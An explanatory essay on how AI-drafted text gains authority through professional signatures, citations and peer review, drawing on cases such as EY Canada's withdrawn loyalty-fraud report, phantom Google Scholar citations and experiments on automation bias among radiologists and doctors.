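# How AI outputs gain authority when professionals sign, cite or review them

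## What does a professional's signature tell the reader?

Professionals increasingly use AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to draft court filings, clinical notes, consulting reports and scientific papers, which they then approve under their own names. Readers usually see only the finished document, with a name, a job title and perhaps a firm's logo. They treat its contents as that person's expert judgement, though a model may have supplied the wording, the numbers or the references. How justified this is depends on what the person did with the draft before approving it, and the document seldom shows that.

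In July 2025, the Canadian firm of Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting groups, completed *Points of Attack*, a report on fraud against customer loyalty schemes. Its "Writing Credits" list two partners and the firm's national cybersecurity leader, but the report contradicts itself on the value of the world's loyalty points. The executive summary puts it at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50 percent of the points going unused. Six pages later, $200 billion is the value of the unredeemed points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The list of resources offers a Forbes article for one version and a report by the consultancy McKinsey for the other. Neither source exists, according to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a May 2026 investigation by GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references.

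By then others had relied on the report. In *Don't click that link*, Mascarenhas (2026) told Australian travellers that EY had found scammers could drain accounts undetected "for weeks or even months", and the Oberon Review, a local paper, ran the same story. When asked how long loyalty fraud takes to detect on average, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all cited the report, which put the figure at 150 to 180 days. After GPTZero's investigation, EY Canada withdrew the report. It said it was reviewing how the publication came about, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

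A model probably wrote the study, though the statement quoted in Information Age neither confirms nor denies it. GPTZero judged 72 percent of the text to be AI-written, a figure repeated in Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*, but the score comes from a detector that GPTZero sells. The dead links and clashing totals are better evidence that something went wrong, since anyone can check them, but careless people make those errors too. GPTZero also found the McKinsey entry in a blog post that the British magazine Financial IT had published six months earlier, and a person could have copied it from there as easily as a model. The Australian journalist had a report by a well-known firm and no sign of any of these problems.

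### Why readers rely on credentials

People can check only a small part of what they believe. A patient cannot read the scan, a shareholder cannot count the stock in the warehouse, and a travel journalist cannot add up the world's unspent air miles. Most knowledge therefore comes from testimony, which in philosophy means being told something by someone else, in speech or in writing. Readers who cannot test a claim consider whether the person making it is likely to know and whether that person would face consequences for being wrong.

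A degree or a licence is evidence that the holder once showed some competence to people able to judge it. Liability gives professionals a reason to be careful, because a negligent doctor may face a lawsuit and a dishonest lawyer may lose the right to practise. Reputation also gives them a reason where no court or regulator is involved, because a firm that has sold advice for decades has more to lose from a bad report than an anonymous blogger has. Someone has *epistemic authority* when others have good reason to accept their word without checking it themselves, though philosophers disagree about what makes such deference reasonable.

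That authority is limited to the professional's field. One of the three people EY credited holds the CISSP, a professional certification in information security. The certification gives a reader some reason to believe the report's claims about stolen passwords, but almost none to believe its estimate of the loyalty market's size. The report presents both kinds of claim in the same confident prose, under the same names.

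It also depends on the expert having applied their expertise to the claim. Before language models, a long, specific and well-referenced document was modest evidence of this, because somebody had to do a lot of reading to produce one. The evidence was always weakened by the possibility that a ghostwriter or junior staff had done that work instead of the signer. A model can now produce a similar-looking document in minutes, so readers have to rely more on the signature. How far they can rely on it depends on what the signer undertook to do.

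### What different professionals vouch for

*Sign-off* is a professional's act of approving a document or claim under their own name or office, whether or not they checked it. The definition includes careless approvals because they look the same on the page as careful ones. Sign-off does not guarantee that the contents are true in any of the professions below. Any definite promise it carries is mostly about the professional's conduct, and that conduct differs greatly between professions.

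In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief, a written argument filed with the court, certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge can punish a lawyer who made none. The lawyer does not certify that the argument is right. The opposing lawyer signs the contrary argument in the same case, and both may have acted properly. But any reasonable inquiry would establish whether the earlier decisions cited in the brief exist, so a reader can fairly take the signature to cover that.

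Auditors give the most exactly worded assurance. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor claims "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty, and reaches it largely by testing samples of transactions and seeking outside evidence, such as confirmations from banks. The audit report sets out these limits, along with the separate responsibilities of the managers who prepare the accounts and the auditor who checks them. Professional rules require the auditor to be independent of the company.

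What a doctor's signature tells the reader depends on the document. A doctor who signs a clinical note adopts it as the record of what the patient reported, what the examination found and what the two of them decided. Colleagues who have never met the patient will act on it. If software drafted the note from a recording of the visit, the doctor can check the draft against memory, but hardly anyone else can check it once the recording is gone. A radiologist who signs a scan report vouches for an interpretation of images that remain on file. In teaching hospitals a trainee often drafts that report, and the senior radiologist who signs it is expected to have looked at the images as well as the draft. By signing either document, a doctor promises competent care, which doesn't rule out mistakes such as a missed tumour.

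Consultants have nothing comparable, because in most countries management consulting is not a licensed profession and no statute defines what a partner's name on a report certifies. A consulting firm owes its duties mainly to the paying client, under a contract that other readers have not seen and usually cannot enforce. EY's loyalty report seems to have been marketing rather than commissioned analysis. International Accounting Bulletin, citing the Financial Times, reports that EY consultants in Canada had used it to promote cybersecurity services. An outside reader of such a document has little to rely on except the firm's reputation. But EY also audits companies under strict rules, and the same brand appears on audit opinions and marketing material, so a newspaper reader who sees "EY found" cannot easily tell what kind of assurance, if any, supports the claim.

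Peer reviewers are an exception because they usually sign nothing. A journal or conference sends a submitted paper to a few other researchers, who advise the editor or organisers whether the work is new, sound and interesting enough to publish. These reviewers are normally anonymous and unpaid, often have no access to the raw data, and seldom repeat the experiments. They don't certify that the findings are true, but the public sees only the label "peer-reviewed" and tends to read it that way.

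Reviewers do not reliably look up references. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference, and found hundreds of invented citations across at least 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had read each paper, but their approval did not mean that anyone had checked those references. The 53 papers are only a little over 1 percent of the total, and an invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong.

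### Signing, citing and repackaging

After a professional signs a claim, others usually pass it on. The *chain* is the sequence of documents and people through which a claim passes from the model to its last reader. People pass authority along the chain by signing, citing or reviewing the claim.

A person or institution that signs a document lends it their standing and becomes answerable for it, to the extent that their profession holds anyone answerable. A writer who cites a report as support vouches at most that the report exists and contains the claim, and leaves responsibility for the claim's truth with the source. Mascarenhas did this openly by attributing the findings to EY. Readers of the story still had two reasons to believe the findings, EY's name and the newspaper's, but only EY was in a position to know where its numbers came from.

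Repackaging a claim as a summary, slide, press release or chatbot answer often drops its supporting references. EY did this to its own report in a web article, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, by Regen, Handa and Galletto. The article reports that loyalty schemes have "more than $200 billion in unredeemed value globally" and that 30 to 50 percent of these points go unused. This combines two incompatible versions of the claim in the report and hardly makes sense, since all unredeemed points are so far unused. The article gives no source for the figure beyond an invitation to download the report, so someone who reads only the web page would not see the Forbes and McKinsey references, whose dead ends might have raised doubts.

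Repackaging can also introduce new mistakes, whether or not AI is involved. Consulting.ca's account of the affair puts the value of unredeemed points at $200 million, a thousandth of the figure in EY's report.

A later reader could work this out from a claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, what people or software did to it, and who checked what. A list of references is a partial provenance record. It gives the supposed origin of a claim but doesn't show whether anyone opened the source. If the references are invented, the list is worse than no list, because it looks like evidence of work.

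### How the errors arise and what counts as a check

Language models generate text piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation given their training and the request. A plausible title and publisher can be a likely continuation even if the work does not exist. Further training and web search make such errors less common, but fluency alone is not evidence that a sentence matches any source.

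A *fabricated citation* refers to a source that does not exist, such as the McKinsey report that EY cited. A *misreported source* is real but does not say what it is cited for. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found many misreported sources in an October 2025 report by KPMG, another of the four big firms, on companies' use of AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence). For a case study of the telecoms company KPN, the agents in the source that best matched the citation were human employees. For a Japanese railway's supposed AI agents, the apparent source was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

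Readers can spot many fabricated citations in seconds because the link is dead. To find a real source that has been misreported, someone has to read it and compare it with the claim, and a reader who only clicks through to a genuine page may be reassured. The distinction also affects the statistics, because GPTZero counts some real sources with garbled titles or authors as "hallucinations", so its totals can be higher than a count of works that do not exist.

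A trained professional might let either kind through because of haste or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists studied this bias in pilots and other operators long before language models, and they distinguish two types of error that result from it. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong machine advice, such as when a consultant puts a model's invented market figure into a report. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as when a consultant runs the references through a checking tool that misses dead links, and nobody notices them. Professional review guards against these errors only to the extent that the reviewer resists the same bias.

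A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and stops. If 5 in every 100 of a model's claims are wrong and the reviewer's catch rate is 60 percent, the reviewer stops 3 of the wrong claims and signs the other 2. A reader would need both the model's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate to know what the signature was worth, and almost never has either.

A high catch rate usually requires an *independent check*, one whose result does not depend on the model's output or on an earlier reviewer's approval. An example is looking for the cited report in McKinsey's own list of publications. Asking the model whether its reference is genuine is not independent, and neither is a second partner's signature given because the first partner had signed. Agreement between documents can mislead in the same way. An EY editor who searched the web for the McKinsey title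 in summer 2025 could have found it in the Financial IT post and might well have taken that as confirmation.

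## How does a model's output lose its origin and gain authority?

A sentence written by a model can become an accepted fact in six steps. The model generates it in the format of professional work, an expert adopts it into a draft, and someone signs the document. Others then cite it, databases index it, and people and later models reuse it. Many outputs skip some of these steps, and many stop at the first because the user discards them. At each step, the next reader tends to learn less about where the claim came from and to gain another reason to trust it.

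### Generation and adoption

A search engine returns a list of documents that the user has to open and judge, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this single text hides how diverse its sources are. If two sources disagree about the size of a market, the user may see only one number. The user also doesn't see whether the model would have given a different number on a second try. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links, which restores some of this information, but the links often disappear when the user pastes a paragraph into a report.

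The model's answer also looks like professional work. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented citations, points out that academic references follow rigid templates, which a model can easily imitate.

When an expert adopts a model's text, it gains the expert's name. Rachel Andrew, who manages a team of writers at Chrome, Google's web browser, describes the effect on technical publishing in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship* (2026). Engineers and other specialists used to send the team rough drafts. The writers assumed the technical content was right, asked mostly about clarity, and worked on the explanation. The team now gets drafts that read well but contain mistakes.

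Andrew gives two reasons. Some specialists write an accurate draft, ask an AI tool to polish it, and don't notice that the tool has changed a line of code or the meaning of a sentence. Others have to cover a wider range of subjects than before and rely on the tool for what they don't know. The writers can't tell which sentences the specialist wrote, so they have to check whether a piece of software has the functions the draft describes and whether the people quoted said those things. This is one manager's account, without error counts, and Andrew reports no serious published mistake at Chrome so far. But it describes a check that can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because the editors had relied on the expert's knowledge and never tested the technical content themselves.

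### Signing without reading

People signed documents they had not read long before chatbots could write them. After the American housing crash of 2008, mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments for lenders, went to court to repossess huge numbers of homes. They proved what borrowers owed with affidavits, written statements made under oath. Courts often decided these cases on the affidavits alone, without hearing a witness.

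Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. That allows little more than a minute for each in an eight-hour day. He compared the main sums with the company's computer records and looked at the borrower's name. He did not read the rest or check that the exhibits were attached, although the affidavit in the Maine case stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached.

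Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits and supplied the figures, and Stephan relied on the lawyers for accuracy. His staff filled in blanks and stamped his name and title, "limited signing officer", but did not verify the contents. A notary, who is supposed to witness the oath, received each document after he had signed it somewhere else. The judge saw a company officer's sworn statement with a notary's stamp, and could not see that each of these people was relying on someone else. ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* reproduces a deposition in which Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase bank claimed only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

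The Maine court found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith. According to Justia's summary of *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the court dismissed the foreclosure and made the lender pay the homeowner's costs of exposing the problem. The lender could still sue again.

The unread affidavits were not mostly false, however. In late 2010 the Federal Reserve and three other US agencies examined 14 mortgage servicers and about 2,800 borrowers' files. They found that signers often had not checked what they swore to, that the servicers lacked records linking the sums in the affidavits to their own accounts, and that many affidavits were inaccurate. Yet the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Errors in the fees were usually small and favoured the borrower as often as the servicer. In a small number of cases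 the foreclosure should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was already paying under a revised plan. The agencies warned that they had sampled too few files to estimate how many such cases there were, and had not gone through full payment histories.

Most of these affidavits were probably right about the debt because the underlying accounts were right. The signature added very little. It would have mattered most in exceptional cases, such as the bankruptcies, which someone might have noticed by reading the file.

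### What a check is worth

The share of signed outputs that are wrong depends on the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80 percent stops 80 of the wrong outputs and signs the other 20, along with the 900 sound ones, so about 2.2 percent of the 920 signed outputs are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 15 percent signs 85 wrong outputs among 985, or about 8.6 percent, which is only slightly better than the 10 percent that would be wrong without review.

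A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent of errors and checks the 920 from scratch will find 16 of the 20 that remain. If the second reviewer signs because the first one did, all 20 will remain.

| Review of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong | Outputs signed | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer, catch rate 15% | 985 | 85 | 8.6% |
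| One reviewer, catch rate 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| The same, plus a second who trusts the first | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, catch rate 80% each | 904 | 4 | 0.44% |

The documents in the last two rows look identical because both carry two names. A reader who assumes that two names mean two checks will expect an error rate of 0.44 percent, when the true rate is 2.2 percent, about five times as high.

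In general, if a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, each reviewer has catch rate *c*, and *n* reviewers check independently, the share of signed outputs that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)^n}{(1-e)+e(1-c)^n}$$

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through every check. The denominator adds the share that are sound, which always pass. *n* is the number of independent checks, regardless of how many people sign. If nobody checks the output before signing, *n* = 0 and the formula gives *e*, the model's own error rate.

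The formula is a simplification. Real reviewers reject some sound work, which slightly raises the share of errors in what is left. They also correct many of the errors they find instead of discarding the document. If the first reviewer in the example corrected all 80 of the wrong outputs they found, 20 of the 1,000 would still be wrong, or 2.0 percent instead of 2.2.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong outputs have dead links and the other 20 misreport real sources. A reviewer who only clicks on links catches 80 percent of the errors. A second reviewer who does the same will find nothing more, even if both work honestly and independently, so the reader still faces an error rate of 2.2 percent. The rate falls to 0.44 percent only if the second reviewer is just as good at finding the errors that the first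 one missed, and those are likely to be harder to find.

### How citation builds authority

Later writers can add to a claim's standing without checking it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how this happened, well before language models, to a medical belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers held that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres.

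Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched the English-language papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 242 that addressed the belief. Greenberg extracted every statement about the belief from these papers, along with the 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data on the question.

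Only ten papers had original data. Four supported the belief, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Later authors gave the four supportive papers 94 percent of the 214 citations to this evidence. They left out the critical results, and no one published a rebuttal of them.

Meanwhile the belief spread through papers that contained no data on the question. By 2007 it had 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of references that link one paper to another, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. The path counts exaggerate the imbalance, because a single citation to a review article with a long reference list creates many paths. But most paths ran through a few review articles. One lay on 63 percent of all the paths, and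 four by the same research group lay on 95 percent.

Qualifications also disappeared. One paper had suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting claims about this timing, and nine of them were to papers that did not discuss it. The same citation habits appeared in eight of the nine funded grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released, sometimes in the case for funding.

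To test whether selective citation was responsible, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who cited the supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. The study measured belief in the claim and did not test whether the claim was true. It covered only one claim, so it does not show how common such networks are.

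### Information cascades

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an *information cascade*, in which people sensibly follow others' choices regardless of their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a simple model. Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new treatment. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see what the earlier people chose but not their clues.

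Ann follows her clue. If she adopts and Bob's clue is also favourable, he adopts too. If his clue is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both have adopted. Carol knows that Ann's clue was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she should adopt even if her own clue is unfavourable. Others therefore can't infer her clue from her choice, so the next person is in the same position and will adopt too, as will everyone after.

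If each clue is right 70 percent of the time, the model leads to a wrong cascade roughly one time in four. Someone who relied only on their own clue would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so a thousand followers are only slightly better evidence than one person. If people could see each other's clues as well as choices, they would eventually settle on the right answer. A signature or citation is like a choice in this model because it shows that someone accepted the claim without showing their evidence for it.

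In theory, a cascade is fragile because it rests on so few clues that a little new public evidence can overturn it. Greenberg doubts that this holds in medicine, where contradicted claims may persist. The papers that challenged the myositis claim had been in print for more than a decade, but no review article mentioned them, so many authors may not have known they existed.

Real citers may also know less than Carol, who had a clue of her own. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that only about 20 percent of people who cite a paper have read it. Most of the others probably copied the reference from someone else's list.

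### Indexing and reuse

*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a submission that Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received in December 2025. It cited a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication", dated 2021. Google Scholar, an academic search engine, listed the paper with 43 citations and credited it to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva.

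Tay, a librarian, explains how a work that does not exist can get an entry in Google Scholar. The search engine extracts the reference lists from the papers it covers and tries to match each reference to a document. If it finds no match, it may create a record marked "CITATION", with a title and a count of the papers that cite the work, but no text. Such records are useful for real books and reports that are not online. An invented reference can get the same kind of record, perhaps once several papers have repeated it. A researcher then finds a catalogue entry with a respectable number of citations and little to show that the paper does not exist.

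Matching can also go wrong by attaching a garbled reference to a real author. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited one of his works. He did not recognise the work, but its title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, a paper posted online without peer review.

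Later models can pick up these traces. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson paper and got the answer that it existed, with a link to another journal's web page as proof. That page only cited the same nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Both versions relied on whatever copies of the reference their searches turned up.

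Better design can prevent some of this. The academic databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create records for references they cannot match. Some research tools have the model insert only a document's ID number, and ordinary software then fills in the author and title from the database. Tay thinks this method nearly eliminates invented references, though the model can still misreport what a real paper says.

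Even an explicit warning may be lost when text is copied. A style guide from the University of Victoria in Canada states on its first page that many of its sample citations are fictitious. One of those samples later appeared, without the warning, as a genuine source in a Canadian report on education, according to the news story *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources*. Either a person or a chatbot may have copied it.

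### Do AI errors spread differently?

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the legal scholar Eldar Haber argues that AI errors can enter professional work through individual users, gain legitimacy from institutions designed for human work, and spread until nobody can tell them from real knowledge. Human errors, on this account, are scattered. One lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and colleagues usually catch the mistake before it spreads far. But a model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers in many firms, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

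This account of human error understates how much people repeat and share mistakes. Beta amyloid's supposed role in myositis spread through hundreds of papers and several grant proposals without a language model. Even the phantom Williamson reference may have begun with people. Tay found papers citing it dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but the publications were so poor that the dates may be false. People who use the same textbook or news agency also share its mistakes.

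There is better evidence that models repeat themselves. Programmers often download packages, which are ready-made software components, and build them into their own work. Models that write code sometimes call for packages that do not exist. In an experiment that Haber cites, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples and found that 43 percent of the invented package names came back consistently when they repeated the same request. In a separate case, someone uploaded a package under an invented name, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone detected it.

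The Williamson phantom is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, featured by Digital Humanities Now, concludes that hallucinated references are predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The abstract, as reproduced by Zhuanzhi AI, describes 137 papers connected with the phantom, with duplication in nearly 30 percent of cases. Authors may have copied the exact duplicates from one another or from Google Scholar. The varied versions are harder to explain by copying alone and suggest that models assembled similar references on separate occasions.

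So if two consultancies ask the same model the same question and publish the same figure, the second report does not increase *n* in the formula above.

Haber also distinguishes the effect from information cascades, arguing that professionals accept a model's text because it looks authoritative, before anyone else has endorsed it. That describes adoption well. But once a lawyer or doctor has signed, later readers infer the claim's quality from that person's choice, as Carol did. This later spread looks much like an information cascade, though the way it starts may be new.

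It is still an open question whether AI errors, once made, spread further than human ones. Haber found no US federal decision from 1980 to 2022 that punished a lawyer for citing nonexistent cases, and more than 75 cases since 2023. Those figures are good evidence that invented precedents have become more common, but they count only errors that courts caught, so they are little evidence of how far uncaught ones spread. Haber acknowledges in a footnote that the known cases are mostly the detected ones, and that a lack of known undetected errors does not prove there are none. Haber offers no method for measuring the spread. A version of Greenberg's method could work by tracing comparable human and AI errors through later documents and counting how often others repeated each one before a correction appeared.

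## How often do experts accept wrong machine advice, and what changes that?

Researchers usually estimate how often professionals catch wrong advice by giving them cases with advice attached, some of it deliberately wrong. They then count how often the professionals reach the right answer when the advice is wrong. Most of these experiments involve doctors, partly because hospitals already use AI to read scans. The share of wrong advice that doctors resisted ranged from about a fifth in some groups to nearly all in others.

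### Wrong advice in medicine

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist and the researchers had supplied the ratings. They made the first 10 correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

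When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 19.8 percent of cases, the middle group in 24.8 percent and even the most experienced in only 45.5 percent. The least experienced group's result is less surprising because its 11 members had been reading mammograms for only five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

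The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone. The drop from 80 percent may partly reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than harm from bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often (12 times in 40) than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

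More recently, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases, and two radiologists had edited them and agreed on the right answers. Each description came with a language model's "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate, typically about 41 percentage points away. No trainee saw both versions of a case.

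Trainees in their first three years often followed the misleading estimates when choosing the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. In the cancer cases, their share of correct decisions fell from 92 to 48 percent. Trainees in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed their decisions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. An AI tool sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The study tested whether readers would still rate the scan as unremarkable.

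| Experiment | Readers | Comparison | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | Right advice | 80% | 20% |
| | Very experienced | Right advice | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior trainees | Right advice | 77% | 45% |
| | Senior trainees | Right advice | 91% | 89% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Inexperienced | No AI | 63% | 23% |
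| | Very experienced | No AI | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but it gave full protection only in the two smaller ones. The aneurysm figures are based on 30 ratings per cell, and the breast study had only ten senior trainees. Those trainees also had an easier task than the mammogram readers. The editors made sure that each written description fitted the right answer, so someone who knew the guidelines could work it out from the text. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide what it shows, and a suggested rating can influence that decision too.

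Language models usually give their advice in prose, with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

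Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for doctors who received some altered ones. A broader score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the altered cases. That is much better than the radiologists did with wrong ratings, though some of these doctors never looked at the advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it.

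All of these are commission errors. Sánchez also describes a test of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They had the same images both times, so the missing mark seems to have reassured them.

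There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of all the misdiagnosed cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians therefore caught about 75 percent of these errors with real patients, much more than the 20 to 46 percent caught in the mammogram experiment, although a doctor can check an electrocardiogram fairly quickly.

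### Wrong advice from people

Someone who accepts a machine's mistake might have accepted the same mistake from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used an online experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to test whether the source matters. Each teacher saw a student's work with a list that marked its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work had either four correct parts and deserved an 8, or one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI grader, and then asked them for their own grade.

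When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague, and 1.6 points away if it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers and counties, the researchers estimated that the error was 0.3 points, or 22 percent, larger with the AI. When the suggestion was too high, the average errors were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, too close to tell apart. Teachers who thought the AI more capable tended to correct the low grade less, but they gave that opinion after grading, so it may not be the cause.

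The suggested grade affected teachers much more than its supposed source did. It was wrong by three points in every version, and teachers on average corrected only a third to a half of that error, even though they could have found the fair grade by counting the correct parts. Some may not have accepted that the count alone should determine the grade, since several commented that grading should take account of a student's circumstances. But Sánchez reports a similar result from an experiment with doctors. The same wrong advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by about as much when it was attributed to an AI as when it was attributed to a human expert.

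Experts also sometimes make the same mistake as a model without having seen its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, the assistant still produced diagnoses, but the doctors couldn't see them.

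When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8 percent where it was hidden. The cases were difficult by design, and many of the same symptoms evidently misled both the doctors and the model. Only the 17-point difference might be automation bias, and its margin of error runs from about −3 to 37 points. Counting every accepted error as deference will therefore overstate the bias. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading a signed document, who gets the error either way.

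### Experts who distrust the machine

Many studies have also examined *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An essay summarised by Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of them found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

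A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, supports the same conclusion. It gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with GPT-4 must have rejected some of its good answers or never obtained them. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting and attachment to first impressions as reasons, but did not test either.

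These results are compatible with automation bias. A doctor may override good advice in a case that looks familiar and accept bad advice in one that doesn't. Five radiology societies warn about both problems in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

A reviewer's catch rate is useful only if they reject wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones, so distrust alone does not make a good reviewer. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer rejects half of all the outputs at random. The reviewer catches 50 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 50 percent, but also rejects 450 of the 900 right ones. Of the outputs that remain, 10 percent are wrong, the same share as before the review.

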